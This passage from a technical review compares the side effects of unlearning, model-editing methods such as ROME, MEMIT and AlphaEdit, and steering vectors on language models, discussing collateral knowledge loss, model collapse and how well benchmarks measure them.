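RMU's results vary just as much within one model. Llama-3.1-8B lost 2 points in Ataee and Triantafillou's test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used RMU on the same base model in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 52.8% when they removed computer security knowledge and to 45.5% when they removed biology knowledge. Forgetting was similar in the two studies, but the retain texts and other settings differed.

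Xiao and colleagues also combined RMU with a technique called CIR, which removes from each weight update the directions in which the model's activations vary most. Many unrelated texts share these directions. With CIR, MMLU stayed at 64.1% for computer security and 63.7% for biology, with about as much forgetting as before. The loss function was the same, so most of the damage must have come from how training changed the weights to reduce it. Knowing whether a method targets hidden states or outputs is therefore not enough to predict the harm.

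Gradient ascent is the exception, because it does badly in nearly every comparison. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), it raised perplexity from 7.5 to over 1,000 on Llama-3.1 and from 12.9 to over 1,000 on Llama-3.2.

### Which knowledge suffers most?

Ataee and Triantafillou also report Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on harmless subjects that are closely related to the hazardous ones. The first row is for ATU, a method that left the model almost unchanged.

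| Method | Computer security | Virology | College biology | Other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 82% | 53% | 77% | 66% |
| RMU | 58% | 49% | 74% | 65% |
| Adaptive RMU | 32% | 31% | 71% | 61% |
| NPO | 58% | 54% | 76% | 63% |
| SimNPO | 48% | 51% | 76% | 61% |

Computer security suffered most by far, losing 24 to 50 points. It has only 100 questions, but the resulting sampling error of about ten points either way is too small to explain those losses. College biology lost at most 6 points, although the researchers removed hazardous biology too, so being in the same broad field as the removed material doesn't by itself predict a large loss. Large losses may occur only when harmless questions depend on the same specific knowledge or vocabulary as the hazardous ones. *PreUnlearn* found that the side effects of gradient ascent similarly declined with distance from the removed material,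 and *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) tries to identify the affected subjects from changes inside the model.

Much of the lost knowledge was still in the model. After brief further fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy on the hazardous questions recovered by an average of 27 points after RMU and 16 after NPO. Accuracy on small sets of related harmless questions also returned to its original level, so these methods had apparently suppressed harmless knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge. Llama didn't recover after gradient ascent, which suggests deeper damage.

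Unlearning in one language can also harm a model's performance in others. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested three model families on TOFU after unlearning in English. The table shows how much utility each model lost, relative to its original score in the same language.

| Test language | Llama 3 | Mixtral | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 3% | 8% |
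| Spanish | 14% | 15% | 19% |
| Hindi | 31% | – | 35% |

The order is the same in every family, which makes this one of the more consistent results. If the retain examples were also in English, nothing in the training directly protected the other languages, which could explain the pattern. The standard versions of all four benchmarks are in English, so they would not show it.

### Are the tests too easy?

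One criticism of these benchmarks is that a model can separate the forget and retain examples too easily. In TOFU and MUSE, researchers fine-tune the knowledge into the model shortly before removing it, so it may be easier to isolate than knowledge from pre-training. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge this kind of criticism and say the field needs more realistic benchmarks.

Ataee and Triantafillou provide some evidence on the side effects of unlearning. For each weight, they measured how sensitive the model's prediction error on a text was to small changes in that weight, and then how far unlearning shifted these sensitivities. When they applied NPO to Llama-3.1-8B on the book part of MUSE, the shift was 13.3% for the book to forget and 0.03% for related text to keep, so NPO looks precise on that benchmark. On WMDP, the shift was larger for harmless text from the same fields (12.2%) than for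 the hazardous text NPO was meant to remove (6.1%).

Measuring these internal shifts can't replace testing the model's answers. Across the twelve methods, the difference in shift between hazardous and neighbouring text was almost unrelated to the difference in lost accuracy between the two (correlation −0.13).

Forget and retain sets can also overlap by mistake. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, found that MMBench, a test for models that read images, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 distinct questions. If a researcher splits it at random, about half of the forget questions also appear in the retain set, so the model trains to both forget and keep the same answers.

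### Do the scores measure forgetting?

A second criticism is that a model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. Khan and colleagues compared 234 unlearned vision-language models with reference models trained only on the retained data. Of the 170 that kept their general accuracy, 132 moved closer to the reference in their scores, but 159 moved further from it in their internal activations. In one test that reordered the answer options, unlearned models still got 25% of the forgotten questions right, compared with 6% for the reference. The ranking of methods by forgetting also reversed once the updates were strong enough to ruin retained accuracy, so a comparison that omits retained accuracy could rank the most destructive method highest.

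Dorna and colleagues responded to such doubts by testing the metrics. They trained 30 models on the facts in question and 30 without them, then checked how reliably each metric told the two groups apart. Word overlap ranked a model that knew the facts above one that didn't 79% of the time. "Extraction strength", which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest, did so 92% of the time and was the best metric overall. But they tested only Llama-3.2-1B and only measures of forgetting, so measures of what a model retains after unlearning still need the same kind of check.

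### What should an unlearned model still know?

The third dispute is over what "unlearning" means, which affects what counts as a side effect. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose reserving the word for making a model indistinguishable from one trained without a precisely specified set of examples. Triantafillou and colleagues (not the group behind TRIAGE) call that "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, as if the model had never seen any example of it.

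These definitions set different standards for the same result. Suppose a model answers 75% of harmless virology questions correctly before unlearning and 60% after. If the goal is to undo the effect of one set of virology papers, and a copy trained without them would score 74%, then 14 of the 15 lost points are collateral harm. If the goal is to undo the effect of all text about dangerous viruses, a copy trained without that text might score only 65%, because some harmless knowledge depends on it. In that case, only 5 of the 15 points would be collateral harm.

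TOFU and MUSE supply a retrained model for comparison, but RWKU and WMDP don't, because pre-training is expensive to repeat. Researchers using RWKU or WMDP therefore have to decide for themselves which neighbouring knowledge the model should keep. A sensible minimum is Ataee and Triantafillou's condition that no question in the retain test should require the information the model is supposed to lose.

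### Which results hold across families?

The damage from gradient ascent and gradient difference appears in Llama, Zephyr, and the Qwen and DeepSeek mixture-of-experts models that Zhuang and colleagues tested. With RMU, both Llama models and Zephyr lost more points on subjects close to the unlearned material than on distant ones. Zephyr lost 25 points on a small set of computer security questions, 18 on related biology and 9 on the rest of MMLU. The evidence for NPO is less consistent, because Zephyr's score on related biology rose slightly.

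These results don't support a general ranking of model families. Mistral-based models lost more than Llama models under RMU in two studies that used shared settings, but Xiao and colleagues produced a larger loss in Llama-3.1-8B than Ataee and Triantafillou found in the Mistral-based Zephyr. Changing the recipe on one model can therefore have a larger effect than changing the model family.

Some methods do work similarly across model families. *Reveal and Release* (2025) reports similar results on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with fluency intact in both. A fair comparison would tune each method separately for each model and compare side effects at equal levels of forgetting. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) comes closer to this for models that process images, using a consistent tuning procedure and covering eight models from four families. Its results still show trade-offs between forgetting, retained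 ability and robustness, so better tuning doesn't eliminate the side effects.

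## What have model editing studies learned about locality and collapse?

Model editing changes one fact and should leave everything else alone. This makes its side effects easier to define and count than those of unlearning, which has to remove a whole topic even though researchers disagree about where a topic ends. Early tests of model editing found very few side effects, but later ones found that mentioning an edited fact could distort the answer to an unrelated question, and that a single edit could leave a model unusable.

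### How ROME writes one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats W, the second matrix of a feed-forward block, as a lookup table. The first half of the block turns a token's residual stream into a vector k, the "key", and W turns the key into the block's output, the "value".

Suppose a researcher wants a model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. There are three steps:

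1. **Find the key.** The researcher puts 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle", records the key at the name's last token each time, and averages the results to get k*.
2. **Find the value.** An optimizer searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when v* replaces the block's normal output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
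3. **Change the matrix.** The researcher adds this to W:

(v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, so it records which directions the model's keys normally use. The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is why it has rank one. For any other key k, the block's output changes by v* − Wk* multiplied by

s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

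The full change applies to the Space Needle's own key, where s is 1, and 5% of it applies to a subject with s = 0.05.

An example with two-entry keys shows what C does. Suppose ordinary text uses the first entry heavily and the second rarely, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k* is (3, 1) and an unrelated subject's key is (3, 0), s is 0.08. Without C, s would be 0.9, and the unrelated subject would get nearly the whole edit.

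*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same update to a state-space model.

### How MEMIT writes many

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits many facts at once and spreads the change across several layers. The paper reports that MEMIT scales to about 100 times as many edits as other approaches.

At each layer, MEMIT stacks the keys of the new facts into a matrix K₁ and the missing part of their values into a matrix R. It then adds

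RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to W. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant λ. As *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, λ sets how strongly the method retains old associations relative to new ones.

With a single new fact, MEMIT's formula has the layer make a fraction q/(1 + q) of the requested change, where q = k₁ᵀC₀⁻¹k₁. If q is 4, the layer makes 80% of the change. Raising λ tenfold cuts q to 0.4 and the fraction to 29%. ROME always makes the whole change, whatever the effect on other keys, whereas MEMIT can protect old facts so strongly that it fails to write the new one.

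### The usual locality score

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts for testing edits. An older test, zsRE, measures locality on unrelated facts drawn from a very wide range, and it was too insensitive to be useful. On GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, every method tested scored between 23% and 25% for locality, including some that badly damaged closely related facts.

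CounterFact instead tests locality with prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects that share the edited subject's original attribute. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The test then gives the model prompts about other people whose mother tongue really is French, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes a prompt if "French" is still more probable than "English", and the locality score is the share of prompts it passes.

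ROME looked precise by this measure. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, passed 83.0% of the prompts before editing and 78.9% after. When ordinary fine-tuning was used to teach it the new fact instead, it passed 10.3%.

The score compares only two tokens, so, like multiple-choice scoring on MMLU, it doesn't show when a meaningless token has become more likely than either. A model so damaged that its probabilities are unrelated to the facts would pass about half the time, so a score near 50% can mean total collapse.

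Meng and colleagues had an early sign that their automatic score missed some differences in fluency. They asked 15 volunteers to compare text from models edited with ROME and with a constrained form of fine-tuning. The volunteers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, even though the automatic score, which falls when word sequences repeat, was almost the same for both methods.

### Mentioning the edited fact

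Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues created CounterFact+, which differs from the original test only in stating the edited fact before each neighbouring question, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives the locality score on the original test and on CounterFact+.

| Model and method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
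| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |

Part of the drop occurs because even unedited models tend to repeat a word they have just read. But ROME lowered GPT-J's score by another 30 points and GPT-2 XL's by another 38. The ranking of the methods also changed. Constrained fine-tuning looked worst or joint worst on the old test and best on the new one, although it is much worse at making an edit hold when the question is rephrased.

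The researchers call these "loud facts". After they edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome, it completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt also mentioned the Louvre. ROME's second step may explain this. The optimizer searches for any output at the subject's last token that produces the new answer, and later tokens can read that output through attention, whatever the prompt is about. The penalty only limits changes to predictions about what kind of thing the subject is.

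The edit also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely, which comparing "Paris" with "Rome" can't detect, so the researchers measured the change in the whole next-token distribution. On GPT-J, stating the edited fact first made this change about five times as large for ROME and eleven times as large for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as large for constrained fine-tuning.

### Collapse after a single edit

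In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model and measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. Each of their three models collapsed after some ROME edits.

| Model | Edits causing collapse | Original perplexity | Highest perplexity after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
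| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68 | 179,838 |
| GPT-J | 85 | 50 | 184,391 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 37 | 7,751 |

The worst model of each type did no better than guessing on two multiple-choice tests and almost never predicted the last word of a passage correctly. These failures are rare, which helps explain why earlier studies missed them. Only 0.4% of the edits broke GPT-J, so a random sample of 100 edits would include no such edit about two-thirds of the time. Even if a sample did include one, its average score would change little.

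The locality score did not reliably detect collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL, which changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, got a perfect locality score of 1. Yet perplexity after the edit was 6,275, and accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning had fallen from 71% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, scored 0 for locality but left perplexity and reasoning unchanged. Two chosen examples can't show how often the score is wrong, but they show that it can both miss a collapse and falsely suggest one.

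Perplexity was a much better indicator of damage. Yang and colleagues produced 23 versions of each model with a wide range of perplexities, and performance on other tasks generally fell as perplexity rose. They recommend using perplexity to detect drastic damage, but not to rank healthy models. It can also miss repetitive text.

### Why some models collapsed and others did not

The same group traced most of these collapses to a flaw in ROME's published code. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, also known as *The Fall of ROME*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the edits that broke a model with 1,000 that didn't. The averaged key, k*, should appear twice in the denominator of the update, k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, but the code replaced one of the two with the key of the subject alone, with no text in front of it.

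The two keys are usually similar, so the error has little effect. But nearly all the edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-word subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and in these models its key is unlike those of other tokens. The two keys then hardly overlap, which brings the denominator close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the harmful edits and 9.60 for the others.

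Dividing by a number 240 times too small makes the edit 240 times too large, so an unrelated subject that should receive 1% of the intended change receives 240% of it.

Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral didn't collapse on such edits, because their tokenizers add a special token at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed that token, these models collapsed too. This is unusually strong evidence about why model families differ, because the researchers changed only the suspected cause. Just comparing GPT-J with Llama might have wrongly suggested that their different layer designs were responsible.

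Using the averaged key in both places prevented the collapse. The highest perplexity among the formerly harmful edits to GPT-2 XL fell from 26,085 to 71. But only 5% of those edits worked, because the prompt still began with the subject and produced the odd key. With random text in front of the prompt, all of them worked, though only 17% held when the question was rephrased. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) also examines these "disabling edits" and provides a rewritten version of the code.

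The 21 edits that broke Llama 2 remain unexplained. Their subjects all end in a full stop, as in "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and the same edits did not harm Llama 3, Mistral or the two older models. Perhaps the first full stop in a text acts as an attention sink in Llama 2, much as the first token does. If so, a full stop in text placed before the subject could change the key, because the subject's full stop would no longer be the first. Researchers could test this by measuring the activation norm at the subject's full stop with and without the added text.

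MEMIT's formula can't fail in the same way because, with one new fact and the same key throughout, its denominator is 1 + q, which is never below 1.

### How many edits each model tolerated

In practice, a model would need many edits, one after another. Li, Liu and colleagues tested sequential editing in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024). The table gives MMLU accuracy for two base models. PMET is another method that locates and changes feed-forward weights.

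| Method and number of edits | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 62.3% |
| ROME, 20 | 44.2% | 61.5% |
| ROME, 50 | 27.0% | 38.6% |
| ROME, 100 | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT, 50 | 45.7% | 62.1% |
| MEMIT, 100 | 44.3% | 24.6% |
| MEMIT, 500 | 0% | 0% |
| PMET, 20 | 45.9% | 0% |
| PMET, 1,000 | 45.7% | 0% |

Scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because the models had to write their answers, and after enough edits they produced empty or random strings. Li and colleagues call this the "muting effect".

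ROME broke Llama 2 and Mistral after about the same number of edits. With PMET, Llama 2 was still intact after 1,000 edits, but Mistral stopped producing answers within 20, a failure that testing on Llama 2 alone would have missed. The study didn't check whether the edits had worked, so PMET may have left Llama 2 intact because its edits failed. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply 107 of the most dangerous edits to GPT-2 XL in sequence, the model didn't collapse, but only 23 of the edits succeeded.

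The two studies also differ on which method is safer. Yang and colleagues applied 107 ordinary CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B. ROME left the model's perplexity at 37.5 and its abilities nearly unchanged, while MEMIT cut its score on a factual question test from 19% to 1%. Li and colleagues found the reverse at 100 edits. Both studies used the same model and the same source of edits, so the settings or the code must account for much of the gap. Scoring doesn't explain it, because Yang and colleagues also used tests with written answers. So none of these edit counts is a fixed limit for a model.

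Li and colleagues' tables only weakly support their conclusion that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly than base models. After 100 ROME edits, tuned Mistral scored 19% and base Mistral 0%, but after 100 MEMIT edits the tuned model scored 0% and the base model 25%. The ROME and PMET figures for tuned Llama 2 are also suspiciously close to those for the base model, so those runs may have used the base model by mistake. After one ROME edit, for example, both scored 15.3% on school mathematics, although before editing the tuned model had scored 20.3% and the base model 14.4%.

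In a test of six Pythia models, ten ROME edits lowered the MMLU score of the 12-billion-parameter model to 3% but left the 1-billion-parameter model at its original 25%. This runs against the conclusion that larger models better resist damage from editing. On a harder reasoning test, all six models fell to 1% or less.

A broken model can appear safer. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement is hateful, Mistral's accuracy rose from 42% to 57% after 100 ROME edits. Damaged models repeatedly score 43.3% or 56.7%, which add up to 100%. A model that gave every statement the same label would get one of these two scores, depending on the label.

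*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that models also lose earlier edits as new ones are made. On GPT-J, ROME forgot almost three times as many edits as MEMIT, and locality fell steadily under both methods.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer for ROME. They added noise to the subject's token vectors so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original hidden state at one token and layer at a time and measured how much the right answer's probability recovered. On average, the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered most at the subject's last token, so ROME makes its edits there.

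*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where tracing suggests the model stores it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a strong tracing effect (correlation −0.13), and in most other layers there was almost no relation.

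The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which probably accounts for most of the variation, so the 94.7% figure is less informative than it seems. This doesn't strengthen the case for tracing, because ROME could overwrite a fact at almost any layer, including those where tracing found little sign of it.

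The researchers found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, models and datasets. Tracing predicted editing success somewhat better when they changed the task to resemble tracing, by making the model give the correct answer despite a noisy subject, but the edited layer was still a much better predictor.

### Limiting the size and direction of edits

Each edit adds a matrix to the weights. If 2,000 edits each add a change of length 1, the total has a length of about 45 when their directions are unrelated and 2,000 when they all point the same way. As the total grows, the edited layers write more content unrelated to the text into the residual stream. Two methods from 2024, PRUNE and RECT, are meant to restrain this growth by limiting or regularizing the changes.

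*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the direction of each weight change. The researchers collect keys from 100,000 facts to preserve and find the directions that those keys don't use, known as the null space. They then project every edit so that it responds only to those directions.

Suppose the preserved keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the new fact's key is (2, 1, 1). After projection, the edit acts only on a key's third entry, so the new fact gets its full change while the preserved facts stay the same, however large the edit is. If the new key were (2, 1, 0), its third entry would be zero and the edit would fail.

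Real keys use every direction at least a little, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as unused when its eigenvalue, a measure of its use, is below 0.01. Eigenvalues grow with the square of the keys' length, so keys ten times as long would make them a hundred times as large, and fewer directions would fall below the cutoff. A fixed cutoff could therefore have different effects in different models, just as a fixed steering coefficient does, though nobody has measured this for AlphaEdit.

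The table gives edit success and then locality after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Edit success is the share of edits for which the new answer is more probable than the old one.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% / 89.5% | 16.2% / 83.1% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% / 51.6% | 98.6% / 63.6% |
| PRUNE | 68.3% / 49.8% | 86.2% / 53.9% |
| RECT | 66.1% / 61.4% | 98.8% / 72.2% |
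| AlphaEdit | 98.9% / 67.9% | 99.8% / 75.5% |

MEMIT still worked on GPT-J but reduced Llama 3's locality score to about 50%. PRUNE restrains the changes that editing makes to a model, but it did no better on Llama 3. AlphaEdit performed best on both models, and Llama 3 edited with it kept its scores on six tests of general ability through 3,000 edits.

AlphaEdit's locality on Llama 3 fell by 22 points, despite a proof that its edits leave preserved facts unchanged. The proof covers only the sampled keys and assumes that they make no use at all of the directions in which AlphaEdit changes the weights. The neighbouring facts that CounterFact uses to test locality may fall outside the sample, and their keys resemble those of the edited subjects, so edits may change them too.

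### Newer models, longer runs and written text

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the success and locality scores on the original models, then applied 2,000 edits to five other models.

| Model | Edit success | Locality before | Locality after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 87.1% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.7% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
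| Gemma-2-2B | 45.3% | 86.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 48.9% | 54.5% | 49.7% |

They suggest that Gemma 2 failed because of its second normalization. AlphaEdit calculates how much the residual stream should change and makes the feed-forward block output that change, but the normalization then rescales it. This explanation is more specific than the one that attributes Gemma's response to steering to normalization, but it is still a conjecture. One could test it with a version of AlphaEdit that accounts for the rescaling.

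The researchers suggest that Phi-3's results may be due to the way it merges several weight matrices into one. One reason to doubt this is that the table shows Phi-3 already close to chance on locality before any edit, so the test apparently couldn't measure its knowledge even then.

After 5,000 edits, edit success and locality were between 46% and 52% in all four models tested, which is what random probabilities would give. But after 10,000 edits, GPT-J's edit success was back at 98%. Facts wiped out by 5,000 edits would not normally return after 5,000 more, and GPT-J declined only gradually on general tests, so a faulty run or measurement at 5,000 is a real possibility. The evidence of long-term damage is stronger for Llama 3 8B. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to separate harmful from harmless requests on XSTest dropped sharply after about 5,000.

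The edited models' written answers were often incoherent, even when their success and locality scores matched those in the original paper. A fault in the code that generates text in batches caused some of this incoherence. When Suresh and Hariharan replaced that code, the unedited models improved but the edited ones remained incoherent. They couldn't determine whether editing or another fault caused this. The method had achieved almost perfect edit scores without anyone establishing that the edited models could write normally.

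### Erased facts can partly return

An edit can also undo an earlier one. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), Schessl used a newer method, AI Engram, which calculates a weight change that erases a concept. He tested three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters, erasing three facts from each, one after another: the Eiffel Tower's location, the Colosseum's location, and the organ that produces insulin.

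In Qwen2-0.5B, the typical probability of each token in the correct Eiffel Tower answer fell from 95% to 0.013% after that fact was erased, then rose to 0.8% after the other two erasures. In Qwen3-0.6B, erasing the insulin fact raised this probability from 0.0002% to 0.005%. The third model, TinyLlama, gave the correct answer a low probability even before erasure and showed no clear effect.

These increases are large in relative terms, but the models would still almost never give the right answer. Qwen2 was also badly damaged by then, so a higher probability might not mean that the fact was returning. The order of the edits had a more striking effect. When Schessl erased the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre from Qwen3 in both orders, the probability for the Colosseum, which he had not edited, was 43% with one order and 0.15% with the other. These are all single measurements on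 very small models, and nobody has yet repeated them with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

### What carries over to steering and unlearning

RMU has a problem similar to loud facts. Unlearned models failed on a harmless question when "SARS-CoV-2" was among the answers, just as an edited model failed when the prompt mentioned the Louvre. In both cases the weights respond to particular words, so a fair test has to include those words in harmless prompts. A steering vector added at every token needs no trigger, so ordinary prompts are more likely to reveal its side effects.

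The finding of Hase and colleagues should also make researchers cautious about choosing a steering layer by how clearly a concept shows up there. They studied editing facts by changing weights, so their finding doesn't prove that such signals are useless for steering, but it does mean that researchers need to test steering at that layer directly.

Protecting the directions that other text uses has already helped in unlearning, where Xiao and colleagues' CIR prevented most of RMU's damage to MMLU scores. AlphaEdit's exact guarantee doesn't transfer, because it relies on changing one linear matrix with known inputs. Steering can't use the idea directly either, because an edit has a key that determines which inputs it affects, while a steering vector is added for every input unless a researcher builds a separate rule for when to apply it.

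The problems of accumulation and order arise because editing changes the model's weights. Two steering vectors added at the same layer give the same sum in either order, and removing them restores the original model because the weights haven't changed. Unlearning does change the weights, so a developer who removes one topic in March and another in June can't assume that the first is still gone, or that the March test results for harmless abilities still hold.

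## Can collateral harm be predicted before the intervention?

Editing and unlearning change a model's weights, so developers would like to predict the damage beforehand. Whether an intervention will have its intended effect and what else it will change are separate questions, though papers often treat them as one. A steering vector, for example, can reliably shift a behaviour and still ruin the grammar of the model's output. Most of the evidence so far is about the intended effect.

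### Do the examples point the same way?

The usual steering vector is the average difference between hidden states for paired examples with and without a behaviour. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between that vector and each pair's difference.

Suppose hidden states have only two entries, and the differences for one behaviour are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The steering vector is their mean, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with it. For another behaviour, the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), so the steering vector is (1, 0) and the cosines are 0.32. All four differences are equally long, but the second steering vector is only a third as long as the first because the larger entries, 3 and −3, cancel out in the mean.

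Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this measure on 36 multiple-choice behaviours in one older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Behaviours with higher agreement showed larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering favoured the wrong answer. Steering pushed the model the wrong way on 29% to 43% of all questions, depending on the wording of the training prompts, and the share for individual behaviours ranged from 3% to 50%.

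A related measure, the discriminability index d′, also predicted success. It is the distance between the two groups' average hidden states along the steering direction, divided by the groups' spread along that direction. If the averages are 2 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

The link between directional agreement and effect size partly reflects differences in steering strength. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the same work, found that individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and over four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, these ratios would imply an agreement of about 0.5 for the most steerable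 behaviours and under 0.25 for the least. Most of the experiments added each vector without rescaling it, so behaviours with poor agreement also got weaker steering. But weaker steering doesn't explain why so many questions moved the wrong way, since a short vector should still push in the direction it points. The share of questions that moved the wrong way is therefore better evidence than effect size that directional agreement itself matters.

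Agreement also depends on the training prompts. When Braun put instructions or worked examples before each question, the differences agreed more closely, probably because every pair contained the same added text. The resulting vectors steered no better, though they may have been at a disadvantage because the test questions lacked the added text. Even so, the result makes it hard to compare agreement scores from differently worded prompts. Chat formats differ between model families, so comparisons between families could have the same problem.

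### The same relation in newer models

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) repeats the test on six instruction-tuned models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. It also reports results for a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups. The table gives each measure's correlation with steerability, defined as in Tan and colleagues' study, across all combinations of question set and layer.

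| Model | Signal-to-noise ratio | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The relation therefore appears in three families. Differences between question sets don't explain it, because the correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was still 0.74 after the researchers controlled for them. But they calculated the correlations separately for each model and didn't test whether a cutoff that worked on Qwen also worked on Llama.

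They also didn't test fluency, and there is some reason to doubt that these measures would predict side effects. In an experiment with artificial hidden states built from known directions, the signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector recovered the true direction (rank correlation 0.91), but not how much the directions overlapped (−0.01). Siu and colleagues suspect that overlapping directions cause side effects. If they are right, a vector could score well on both measures and still do a lot of damage.

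### A study that found no relation

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict all this. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, pirate talk and impressions of Marie Curie. The gap between positive and negative examples did not predict how strongly the steered text showed the behaviour (correlation −0.045).

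Their measure is the size of the gap, whereas directional agreement measures its consistency. In the two-entry example, doubling every difference would double the gap but leave agreement unchanged. The paper is also unclear about which gap it used, describing the predictor once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores between the two sets of training examples.

This doesn't fully remove the tension, because the more steerable behaviours in Braun's data did have larger gaps and longer steering vectors. Differences in how the studies scored success may explain the rest. Braun measured a shift between two answers, which should usually grow as the vector gets longer. Bas and Novak had a judge model rate free text at steering strengths from 1 to 20, and the ratings rose at first, then fell as the text broke down. A longer vector would cause that breakdown at a lower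 strength. Bas and Novak also used the final trait score instead of the change from the unsteered model, so a trait the model already showed could look easy to steer.

The results don't directly conflict. Consistency predicts shifts between two fixed answers fairly well, while size is a poor guide to how well a trait comes through in free text. It is still unknown whether consistency also predicts success in free text, and calculating directional agreement for Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours would help answer that.

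Their study also shows why the intended effect and the damage need separate forecasts. Steering scored slightly higher than a plain instruction on expressing personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100). But across all behaviours, the steered text averaged 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for instructed text.

### Forecasting from the logit lens

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens, which reads a next-token prediction from an intermediate layer, and measures the share of prompts for which that prediction is already correct. In Gemma-2-2B, this share was zero for the first 16 layers on all five main tasks, including arithmetic and capital cities, and rose sharply near the end of the network.

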